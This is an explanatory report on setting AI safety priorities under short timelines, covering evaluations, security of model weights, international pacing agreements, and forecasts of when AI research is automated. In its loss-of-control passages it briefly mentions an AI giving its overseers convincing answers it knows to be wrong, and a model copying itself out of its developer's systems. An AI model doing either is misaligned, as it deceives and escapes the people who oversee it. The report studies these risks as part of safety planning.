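# Setting AI Safety Priorities When Time May Be Short: Evaluation, Security and International Coordination

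## What has to be chosen, and why time changes the choice

AI safety work tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. The people who fund, regulate or do this work have limited money and staff, and the measures they can take differ greatly in how long they take to carry out. Some take weeks, as when METR, an outside evaluator, worked from 12 August to 29 October on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

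Other measures may take a decade or more to have an effect. A funder can back candidates for state office in the hope that some of them rise to national posts, or pay for programmes that draw high-school students into the field. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) rates both as more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 or 2045 rather than in 2027. The students will still be in school in 2027, but if full automation comes in 2045, a funder who bought only quick studies will have neglected work that needed an early start.

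### AGI, timelines and lead times

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, but definitions set different thresholds. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for them with the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) plans for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2024) counts AI as AGI if it can perform 95 per cent of the remote work that existed in 2022.

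Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they define it differently. The systems that Hendrycks and colleagues tested did well on knowledge but badly on storing long-term memories, so they failed a standard that requires parity across the whole range, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most such definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general.

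Automated AI research is a narrower milestone, reached when AI systems, with little or no human work, do the research that produces better AI systems. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a different milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Writing code is a large part of AI research, but the research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running.

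A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some named level of capability. People with "short timelines" expect automated AI research within about three years, or at least plan for that case. The choice of milestone matters because different milestones can be reached at different times. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the time until a system has certain capabilities, the time until it changes the physical world, and the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome.

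The choice between measures also depends on the window for action and the lead time. The window for action is the time left for a measure to affect the decisions that matter. The lead time is the time from starting work on a measure to having it in force and working, including hiring, negotiating and building. Suppose that an inspection scheme for data centres has a lead time of four years, and that an official sees a 40 per cent chance of automated AI research within three. If the scheme is useless once AI research is automated, it has at most a 60 per cent chance of being ready in time, even if the negotiations succeed. If companies or governments deliberately slow the development of the most advanced ("frontier") systems, the window lengthens and slower measures have a better chance of being ready in time.

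### Three families of measure

The first family is testing. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or could be made to do. Shah and colleagues describe the procedure for dangerous capabilities. Staff work out a plausible route to severe harm, build tasks that test the skills it would require, and decide in advance what score would indicate a real danger. A model that scores below this threshold needs no special safeguards against that harm. If it scores above, the developer adds safeguards and has a team try to break them.

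Testing is most relevant to loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop them. An early sign might be a system that gives its overseers convincing answers even though it has information showing that they are wrong. The likelihood of the worst outcome remains deeply contested. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) offers a personal judgement that smarter-than-human AI has about a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone.

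Security means protecting a model's weights and the research behind it from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A thief can then strip out its safeguards and use it to attack, say, a power grid. One precaution that Shah and colleagues describe is to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights on their own, by building software that lets researchers do their ordinary work without handling the files directly. RAND, a policy research organisation, grades the protection of weights on a five-step scale. Research secrets need protection too, since a rival who learns the training methods can build a similar model without stealing one. Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, adds that a model might copy itself out of the developer's systems, and that in either case most other safety work loses its value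 because nobody can guarantee that whoever runs the copy will apply it.

Agreements between several developers or countries address a problem of competition, in which AI developers who fear losing ground can cut testing short even when all of them would prefer to take more care. Fishing crews face a similar problem when each would accept a smaller catch only if the others did. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. In a September 2026 letter, New York State Assembly lawmakers asked all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could check (New York State Assembly, 2026). Without such checking, called verification, each party has to take the others' word.

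Each family depends partly on the others. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) reports an argument by the safety researcher Paul Christiano that if adversaries can steal weights and algorithmic advances from the leading companies, slowing down becomes harder even after the companies discover that their systems are dangerous. An agreement on pace also needs evaluators who can measure it. A funder who ranks the families separately will miss some of these dependencies.

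### Why planners watch for automated AI research

Many of these writers plan around automated AI research because of what they expect to follow it. Once AI systems do the research, better systems can produce better successors, and developers can run many copies at once. In Hobbhahn's scenario, AI companies have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers a year after the first one appears. Shah and colleagues think a runaway loop of this kind is plausible and would leave people very little calendar time to notice a problem and react. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, told Lawfare in an interview that automating AI research sets off the scenario's "intelligence explosion".

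The other reason is that fewer people may have a say later. Jurkovic expects outside safety researchers to become largely irrelevant after automation, as secrecy widens the gap between what companies know and what the public knows. Even inside a company, the open questions would be about allocation, such as whether safety gets 0.1 per cent or 25 per cent of the computing power. The evidence so far is mixed. METR's staff gained inside access to Anthropic in 2026 and published their main conclusions, but the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

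Neither expectation is secure. Hobbhahn acknowledges researcher Tamay Besiroglu's counter-argument that a hardware shortage might slow the loop, since automated researchers still need chips to run experiments. Jurkovic thinks the choice between definitions of AGI hardly matters, because automated research would soon satisfy all of them, but a reader replied beneath the essay that an AI could do most remote jobs and still fail at the low-level programming that much research depends on. Scientific American's June 2026 article on Anthropic's warning was headlined *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

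AI research can also be automated gradually. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument had missed the possibility of a substantial speed-up before research is fully automated. Fortune (2026) reported that by June Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, while people still ran the research. The time available for some measures may therefore shrink well before anyone announces that AI research is automated.

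### Who chooses, and what they can do

Company leaders can act fastest because they need no new law to delay a release, let outside testers in, restrict access to model weights or move computing power to safety research. Their main constraint is competition. Hobbhahn imagines a company that sincerely expects AGI by 2027 and promises to carry out any plan it receives, as long as the plan delays the company by no more than three months. Safety planners often assume a limit of this kind.

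Unlike others, governments can compel as well as persuade, but their speed depends on the instrument they use. The executive branch can move in days. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That month President Trump also signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Legislation is slower, and Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* notes that scholars of regulation have long worried about technology outrunning the law. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* blames slow legislators for what Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime",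 in which the government acted quickly but without clear rules.

Funders need capable people to spend their money. Forethought expects talent to be scarcer than money if time is short, because few projects could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars before new organisations had found and trained their staff. With more years, a funder can build those organisations up gradually. Even if time is short, funders can make small grants quickly, such as the prize Hobbhahn suggested for the best short-timeline plan.

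An individual researcher can start immediately and mainly has to choose where to work. Jurkovic advises people outside the AI companies to multiply the importance of a line of research by the probability that a company will use it. By this measure, even an excellent idea may not be worth pursuing if it has no route into a company. Employees are closer to the decisions and can also act together. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists "Pacing the frontier" among the year's statements from the industry. More than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies signed this call for an international effort to develop technical and governance tools. People without technical training can lobby companies and lawmakers.

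### How the question arose

Researchers had already published safety checklists for advanced AI, but calls for plans that would work within three years emerged around the end of 2024. OpenAI had just announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers and whose test results surprised many forecasters. In a December 2024 essay, Jurkovic drew on workshops with about 50 participants to ask what people should do if AGI were three years away. In January 2025 Hobbhahn complained that there was no detailed public plan for this and asked AI companies to publish theirs. He sketched one himself, assuming no scientific breakthroughs, no major treaties and no company willing to stop racing. Some readers replied that a plan built around government action would look very different.

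Events in the same weeks disrupted older plans. A new US administration took office with little interest in regulating AI, which weakened strategies that depended on US regulation or on European rules spreading to America. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's earlier reasoning model at much lower cost, so it no longer looked safe to assume a long American lead. OpenAI and its partners announced that they intended to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Observers also expected companies to keep their best models in-house for longer, where rules triggered by public release would not apply to them.

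AI companies soon took short timelines seriously in their own documents. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found no other AI company with an official date and expressed doubt about Anthropic's. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered powerful AI plausible by 2030 and concentrated on "anytime" measures, which a developer could add quickly to its existing training methods.

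Doubts about the urgency arose early in the debate. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suspected that AGI might seem imminent indefinitely, and proposed that people worried about AI catastrophe seriously reconsider if 2028 arrived and the situation felt much as it had in mid-2025. Forethought's note of January 2026 asked whether effort aimed at short timelines really achieves more. Forecasts also moved in both directions. By February 2026, Jurkovic's median date for AGI had slipped from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029, while in April Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates for the Automated Coder earlier.

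The question came up again, more urgently, after METR's report of November 2026. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) asked which efforts could produce results within 6 to 12 months, and judged that most non-technical people in AI safety were working on things that could not. Mowshowitz warned against plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and also against plans with no fallback if the crucial events come later.

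By then AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had produced its own plan. *AI 2040* describes a world that delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040 and makes all AI research public. In an essay on pacing at the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, read that essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland replied that safety would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal.

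## Estimating how much time is left

The necessary length of a slowdown depends partly on when automated AI research would arrive without one. Forecasters disagree about that date by years, and some have revised their own estimates by just as much. Planners can still use these forecasts if they know the evidence and assumptions behind each one.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because scores on ordinary tests give little idea of what a model could do at work. METR times people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. A model with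 a one-hour horizon would fail about half of the tasks that take people an hour, though it might finish the others in minutes.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by 20 November 2026 the best public models had reached a time horizon of about 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 it had been about an hour.

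Suppose a planner wants to know when the horizon will reach a working month of 167 hours. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the present level:

log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ log₂(6.2) ≈ 2.6

At 3.6 months each, 2.6 doublings take roughly nine and a half months, which gives early September 2027. The date depends heavily on the target, though. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months, and nobody knows which horizon an AI would need to do research unaided.

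The starting point is uncertain too. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so the working-month horizon in the calculation above could be about five months away or almost fourteen.

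Long tasks make the problem worse, because METR has few of them and often has to guess how long a person would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra, reports that the March 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March considered this much too low. METR's November figure is close to the January prediction, although the tasks have changed and the numbers are not strictly comparable.

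The doubling time has also varied. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Some of the variation comes from the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Limits on computing power may slow the trend. Companies have recently put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That amount cannot keep growing as fast once it takes up a sizeable share of a company's total, so *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If the doubling time went back to seven months, AI would be about 18 months away from completing tasks that take a person a working month.

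### Work that the tests miss

Even an accurate time horizon describes only tasks whose results someone can check. Reinforcement learning works best on those tasks, so progress on them may be faster than progress on others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried some work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research needs this kind of judgement, for instance when researchers must choose a direction months before they can know whether it was right.

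Passing a test is also easier than producing work that an employer would accept. METR reported in one of its *Notes* in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed their projects' automatic tests. In July, METR (2026) reported that AI agents outperform people when both have a small budget for a problem but fall behind when both have a large one, because additional money stops helping the agents sooner. If additional money helped agents for as long as it helps people across all of frontier AI research, many definitions of automated AI research would be met.

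The writer Ramez Naam thinks AI performs much worse in real work than on tests. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs inside those companies. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's current rate, a planner who used OpenAI's figure would expect AI to reach any given horizon about 18 months later than one who used the benchmark estimate. The delay would be longer if Naam is right that the internal figure is also growing more slowly.

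This comparison calls for caution because Naam reconstructed the benchmark horizons from a separate index of AI capability and had little or no Anthropic data. Critics replied that Anthropic may be far ahead and that some tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible. Still, Naam's figures are a good reason not to assume that a 27-hour horizon means companies can already hand over 27-hour pieces of ordinary work to AI.

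### How the AI Futures Project produces its dates

The AI Futures Project tries to account for several of these complications in a simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the version of December 2025, which has three stages:

1. The first stage estimates when AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. It takes METR's trend and a guess about the time horizon this would require, then adjusts for possible shortages of chips, investment and energy, for the help AI already gives researchers, and for the possibility that successive doublings become easier.
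2. The second stage covers "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all human AI researchers obsolete. Faster coding helps here, but a company may not have enough computing power to run all the experiments its AI can write.
3. The third stage follows AI as it improves itself. Progress speeds up if research taste improves quickly enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Otherwise the explosion can fizzle out until more computing power arrives.

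Each run of the simulation uses different values for the uncertain quantities, and many runs together give a distribution of dates. Some of these values come from data, and the forecasters guess the rest. They then adjust the result by hand. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Lifland's final distribution had a 10 per cent chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance of one after 2085.

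The group has moved its dates both earlier and later since *AI 2027*. It has also changed the milestone it emphasises, so some rows below are not directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Superhuman coder, similar to the Automated Coder | 2027 to 2028 in the model; 2030 in Lifland's overall view |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo); 2032 (Lifland) |
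| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo); mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 (all the forecasters) |

The forecasters gave later dates in December 2025 more because they had changed their model than because of new evidence about AI. They had decided that the old model overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. New evidence played a larger part in the spring. Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland), partly because new models had kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and reduced the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80 per cent success, from three years to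 one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

The latest change in the forecasts followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been below 4 per cent. When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched this speed-up, the median arrival date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending workers' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.

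All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The agreement of several methods on 2027 is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them share the METR estimate as an input, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The result also depends on what happened earlier in the year. When the forecasters added the assumption that AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold in May, the simulated dates became later. They published in a hurry and warned of possible errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion. As recently as February, METR's Thomas Kwa had simplified the group's model to eight parameters and obtained 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032.

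### One forecaster's changes of mind

Nikola Jurkovic works on METR's time-horizon measurements, yet Jurkovic's median forecast for AGI has twice moved by two years. In December 2024 it was the end of 2027, and the announcement of o3 hardly changed it because Jurkovic had already expected fast progress. By February 2026 it had moved to the end of 2029, after a year of steady gains without the leap that some forecasters had thought possible. Greenblatt, for example, had seen a reasonable case for eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but found that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. In November 2026 Jurkovic moved the median back to the end of 2027, citing METR's study of Anthropic as the main reason.

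Forecasts also differ in whether they allow for deliberate delay. In a comment beneath the 2024 essay, Jurkovic gave mid-2029 as the median for superintelligence, largely because treaties, pauses, sabotage or war might delay it. The November 2026 date and the latest AI Futures dates assume no deliberate slowdown. Someone trying to bring about a slowdown needs a forecast that assumes none, because it gives the date by which the slowdown would have to begin.

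A funder who planned everything around Jurkovic's median would have abandoned slow projects in 2024, resumed them in early 2026 and dropped them again in November. Using the whole distribution avoids much of this switching. Lifland's December 2025 forecast had a median in 2032, but its 10 per cent chance of a date before mid-2027 was already enough reason to have some fast measures ready.

### Evidence from Google and OpenAI

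The November revisions rely heavily on evidence from one company. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

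A few weeks later, however, in an interview on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of the lab's leadership called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, because AI might contribute more to each new model while other sources of progress weaken and the overall pace stays the same. But a planner should give the measured index more weight than a remark in an interview, at least until Google publishes newer figures.

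OpenAI's data give further support to short timelines. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of its models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and measure loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

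AI may not be the cause. In a LessWrong comment (*gw's Shortform*), gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of ordinary human research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but agrees it is possible. The test sample was small, and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces.

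Loss is also a poor guide to when AI will be able to do research. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and nearly all the progress in that period came from later training, so loss would not have shown it. The faster fall in 2026 suggests that pretraining, which had almost stopped producing progress at OpenAI, is producing it again, but it does not mean that automated research will arrive seven times sooner.

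Anthropic's speed-up may have an ordinary explanation too. The research group Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities to the arrival of reasoning models. nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has run since 2024, that this acceleration was OpenAI's. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have been catching up on reasoning training, which would be a one-time gain. Planners can look for evidence in Anthropic's 2027 progress, which should be fast but steady if the company was catching up, but should keep accelerating if AI is doing more and more of the research.

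### Whether AI can produce new ideas

Some researchers doubt that such trends can justify confidence. In the dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Abram Demski gives about a 50 per cent chance that AI will be rapidly improving itself by 2029. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asks why success on more and more tasks should lead anyone to expect truly original ideas. Benson-Tilsen holds that a strong mind depends on many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have found only a few of them.

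Demski replies that AI companies have already changed their methods twice, first by training on human feedback and then by training models to reason, and that they can keep trying after each failure. Demski adds that AI may not need every human ability, since an AI that is good enough at research could help supply the rest. Demski also acknowledges that such views are fragile. Demski's median estimate for the arrival of superintelligence is decades away after talking mostly to Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo.

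Some of the evidence in the dialogue is now out of date. Demski had found that models made basic logical errors when they tried to prove new theorems, but AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Unlike a proof, though, a choice of research direction usually cannot be checked, at least not quickly. The useless evaluation designs in METR's November tests suggest that Benson-Tilsen's doubt is still partly justified for such choices.

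### From a forecast to a starting date

A planner can turn this disagreement into a probability distribution by weighting each view and estimating how likely automated AI research would be by various dates if that view were right. The numbers here are only illustrative.

| View | Weight | By mid-2027 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is already speeding up its own development | 40% | 25% | 60% | 85% |
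| Progress is fast but steady, and judgement lags | 40% | 0% | 15% | 40% |
| Important ideas are still missing | 20% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Combined | 100% | 10% | 30% | 52% |

To get the bottom row, the planner multiplies each chance by the weight of its view and adds the results. For the end of 2027 this is 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 0, or 30 per cent.

The next step is to decide when a measure must be in force, which may be before the milestone. Subtracting the measure's lead time from that date gives the latest starting date. Suppose a funder wants outside evaluators working inside an AI company three months before research is automated, so that the company has time to act on what they find. Hiring the team, negotiating access and preparing the tests will take nine months. If automation comes at the end of 2027, the evaluators must be working by the end of September 2027, and the funder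 must start by the end of December 2026.

The combined forecast puts the chance of automation by the end of 2027 at 30 per cent, so a December start has a 70 per cent chance of being in time. For a 90 per cent chance, the funder would have had to start in mid-2026. Waiting until the end of June 2027 for clearer evidence would reduce the chance to about 59 per cent, assuming the risk is spread evenly through 2028. If the risk is also spread evenly through the second half of 2027, shortening the lead time from nine months to six, perhaps by borrowing experienced staff, would raise the chance for a December start to about 80 per cent.

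## Weighing short timelines against long ones

A forecast gives the probability of each timeline, but a planner also has to estimate leverage, which is how much a given effort would improve the outcome if that timeline turned out to be true. A timeline's weight in a plan is its probability multiplied by the planner's leverage in it.

People who share a forecast can therefore plan very differently. Suppose two people accept the combined forecast above, which gives a 30 per cent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2027. One is an engineer on an AI company's safety team, who thinks a month of work would achieve four times as much if automation comes that early. For the engineer, the early scenario has a weight of 0.3 × 4, or 1.2, and everything later has a weight of 0.7 × 1, so the early scenario gets 63 per cent of the total. The other person teaches AI safety to high-school students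 and could achieve a tenth as much if time is short, so for the teacher the early scenario gets 4 per cent.

The argument that early scenarios deserve more attention than their probability alone would justify is at least a decade old. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) expected that extra work on a risk would bring diminishing returns and that more people would work on these risks in future. If both are right, a person who works on an early risk now is one of few and can take on the most useful tasks. For AI, the paper suggested that people may be investing too little in the case where it comes soon, even if that case is unlikely, because they will have no later chance to deal with it.

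### When the important decisions fall

In June 2026, Trevor Levin quantified this argument in *Timelines to what?*, written for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety work. Levin began by dating scenarios by when people will make the most important decisions, rather than by what AI can do. Some of these decisions have probably already been made. Others will come shortly before or after someone builds a system that could cause human extinction, and if humanity avoids extinction, people will still have to decide what to do with very powerful AI.

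Levin mostly defers to Ryan Greenblatt on AI capabilities, and took Greenblatt's views to imply a 25 per cent chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by March 2031. When Levin asked how the importance of decisions is spread over time, Greenblatt endorsed roughly 15 per cent before 2029, 25 per cent from 2029 to 2032, 20 per cent from 2033 to 2036, and 40 per cent after that. On these figures, about 60 per cent of the importance falls after 2032, even though automation is as likely as not to have arrived by March 2031.

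Levin then multiplied each share by an estimate of leverage relative to the years 2029 to 2036. Work aimed at the years before 2029 counts three times as much, and work aimed at the years after 2036 counts a third as much. The products add up to 103.3, and dividing each by that total gives the final shares. The right-hand half of the table repeats the calculation with multipliers closer to 1.

| Period | Decision importance | Levin's multiplier | Product | Share | Milder multiplier | Product | Share |
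|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% | 1.5 | 22.5 | 24% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% | 1 | 25 | 27% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% | 1 | 20 | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% | 2/3 | 26.7 | 28% |

With the same forecast but the milder multipliers, the share for the period before 2029 falls from 44 per cent to 24, and the period after 2036 becomes the largest of the four. A different forecast can also lead to nearly the same plan. If a planner doubles the probability of the period before 2029 to 30 per cent, shrinks the other three in proportion and uses the milder multipliers, the first period gets 43 per cent, almost exactly Levin's figure. People who argue about timelines are therefore sometimes disagreeing about leverage.

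The multipliers are the weakest part of the calculation. Levin got them by "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and says they may be totally wrong. They are also partly out of date, because in 2024 a project had four or five years to affect decisions made before 2029, and now it has two.

The reasons for favouring short timelines are stronger than the numerical estimates. Levin condenses Greenblatt's case into two points. First, if powerful AI takes longer to arrive, world leaders and many others will probably start working on the problem, so each person who works on it today adds less to the total. Second, the near future is easier to plan for, because people probably know which companies and countries would build powerful AI by 2028, which methods they would use, and which politicians would be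 in charge.

Work on short timelines can quickly become less neglected, though. If many researchers and funders switch to plans for 2027 because of METR's November report, the next person to join them will add less than Levin's survey respondents assumed. Knowing who the politicians are helps only if they are willing to listen. An official who thinks the present US administration will never regulate AI might reasonably expect to have more influence after January 2029.

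The choice also depends on how likely catastrophe seems. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely overall will tend to see most of the danger in the shortest timelines, where nobody is ready, and so has a reason to focus on those. But someone who thinks short timelines almost certainly end in catastrophe has a reason to focus on longer ones, because extra effort does the most good where the outcome is still in doubt.

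### A decision that the multipliers settle

Some choices can be made without precise multipliers. Levin gives the example of a person deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make each later year of work 40 per cent more effective until 2036, and would make no difference after that.

If the person plans around a single date, the end of 2033, the two options tie. Starting work at once gives seven years of work, and taking the degree gives five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is also seven. Weighting by decision importance slightly favours the degree. Going straight to work earns the first three shares in full, or 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, while taking the degree loses the first share but raises the other two, for 1.4 × 45 = 63. Levin's multipliers raise the first share to 45, so going straight to work then wins by 90 to 63.

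Skipping the degree comes out ahead once the multiplier for the period before 2029 passes 1.2. Even at the milder figure of 1.5, it leads by 67.5 to 63. So a person who is confident that early work has at least a modest advantage can decide without knowing whether the multiplier is 1.5 or 3. A funder dividing a budget needs to know which is right, because the first period's share differs so much between the two. Levin does not treat the shares as an instruction to rearrange the whole field, and is unsure whether the field's present allocation is far from them.

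### What success is worth in each scenario

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor challenged the usual case for prioritizing short timelines in a January 2026 note for Forethought. They argue that it considers how much people can reduce the risk of an AI takeover but leaves out how good the future would be without one. Preventing a takeover does less good if a small group then seizes power or a war follows.

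They compare three dates for full automation of AI research. If it comes by the end of 2027, one of today's leading US companies will very probably achieve it first, with no binding international agreement on the most powerful AI in place and very fast progress afterwards. If it comes in 2035, governments and companies will have had a decade to get used to AI, and progress after automation will probably be slower, but China will have a substantial chance of leading. If it comes in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

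For each date, MacAskill and Taylor separately estimated the chance of clearing each of four hurdles, assuming that AI has not taken over and that the world has cleared the earlier hurdles. These are Taylor's figures.

| Hurdle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly everything: avoided | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics: avoided | 97% | 96% | 95% |
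| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| People reflect well on their values and bargain well with each other | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

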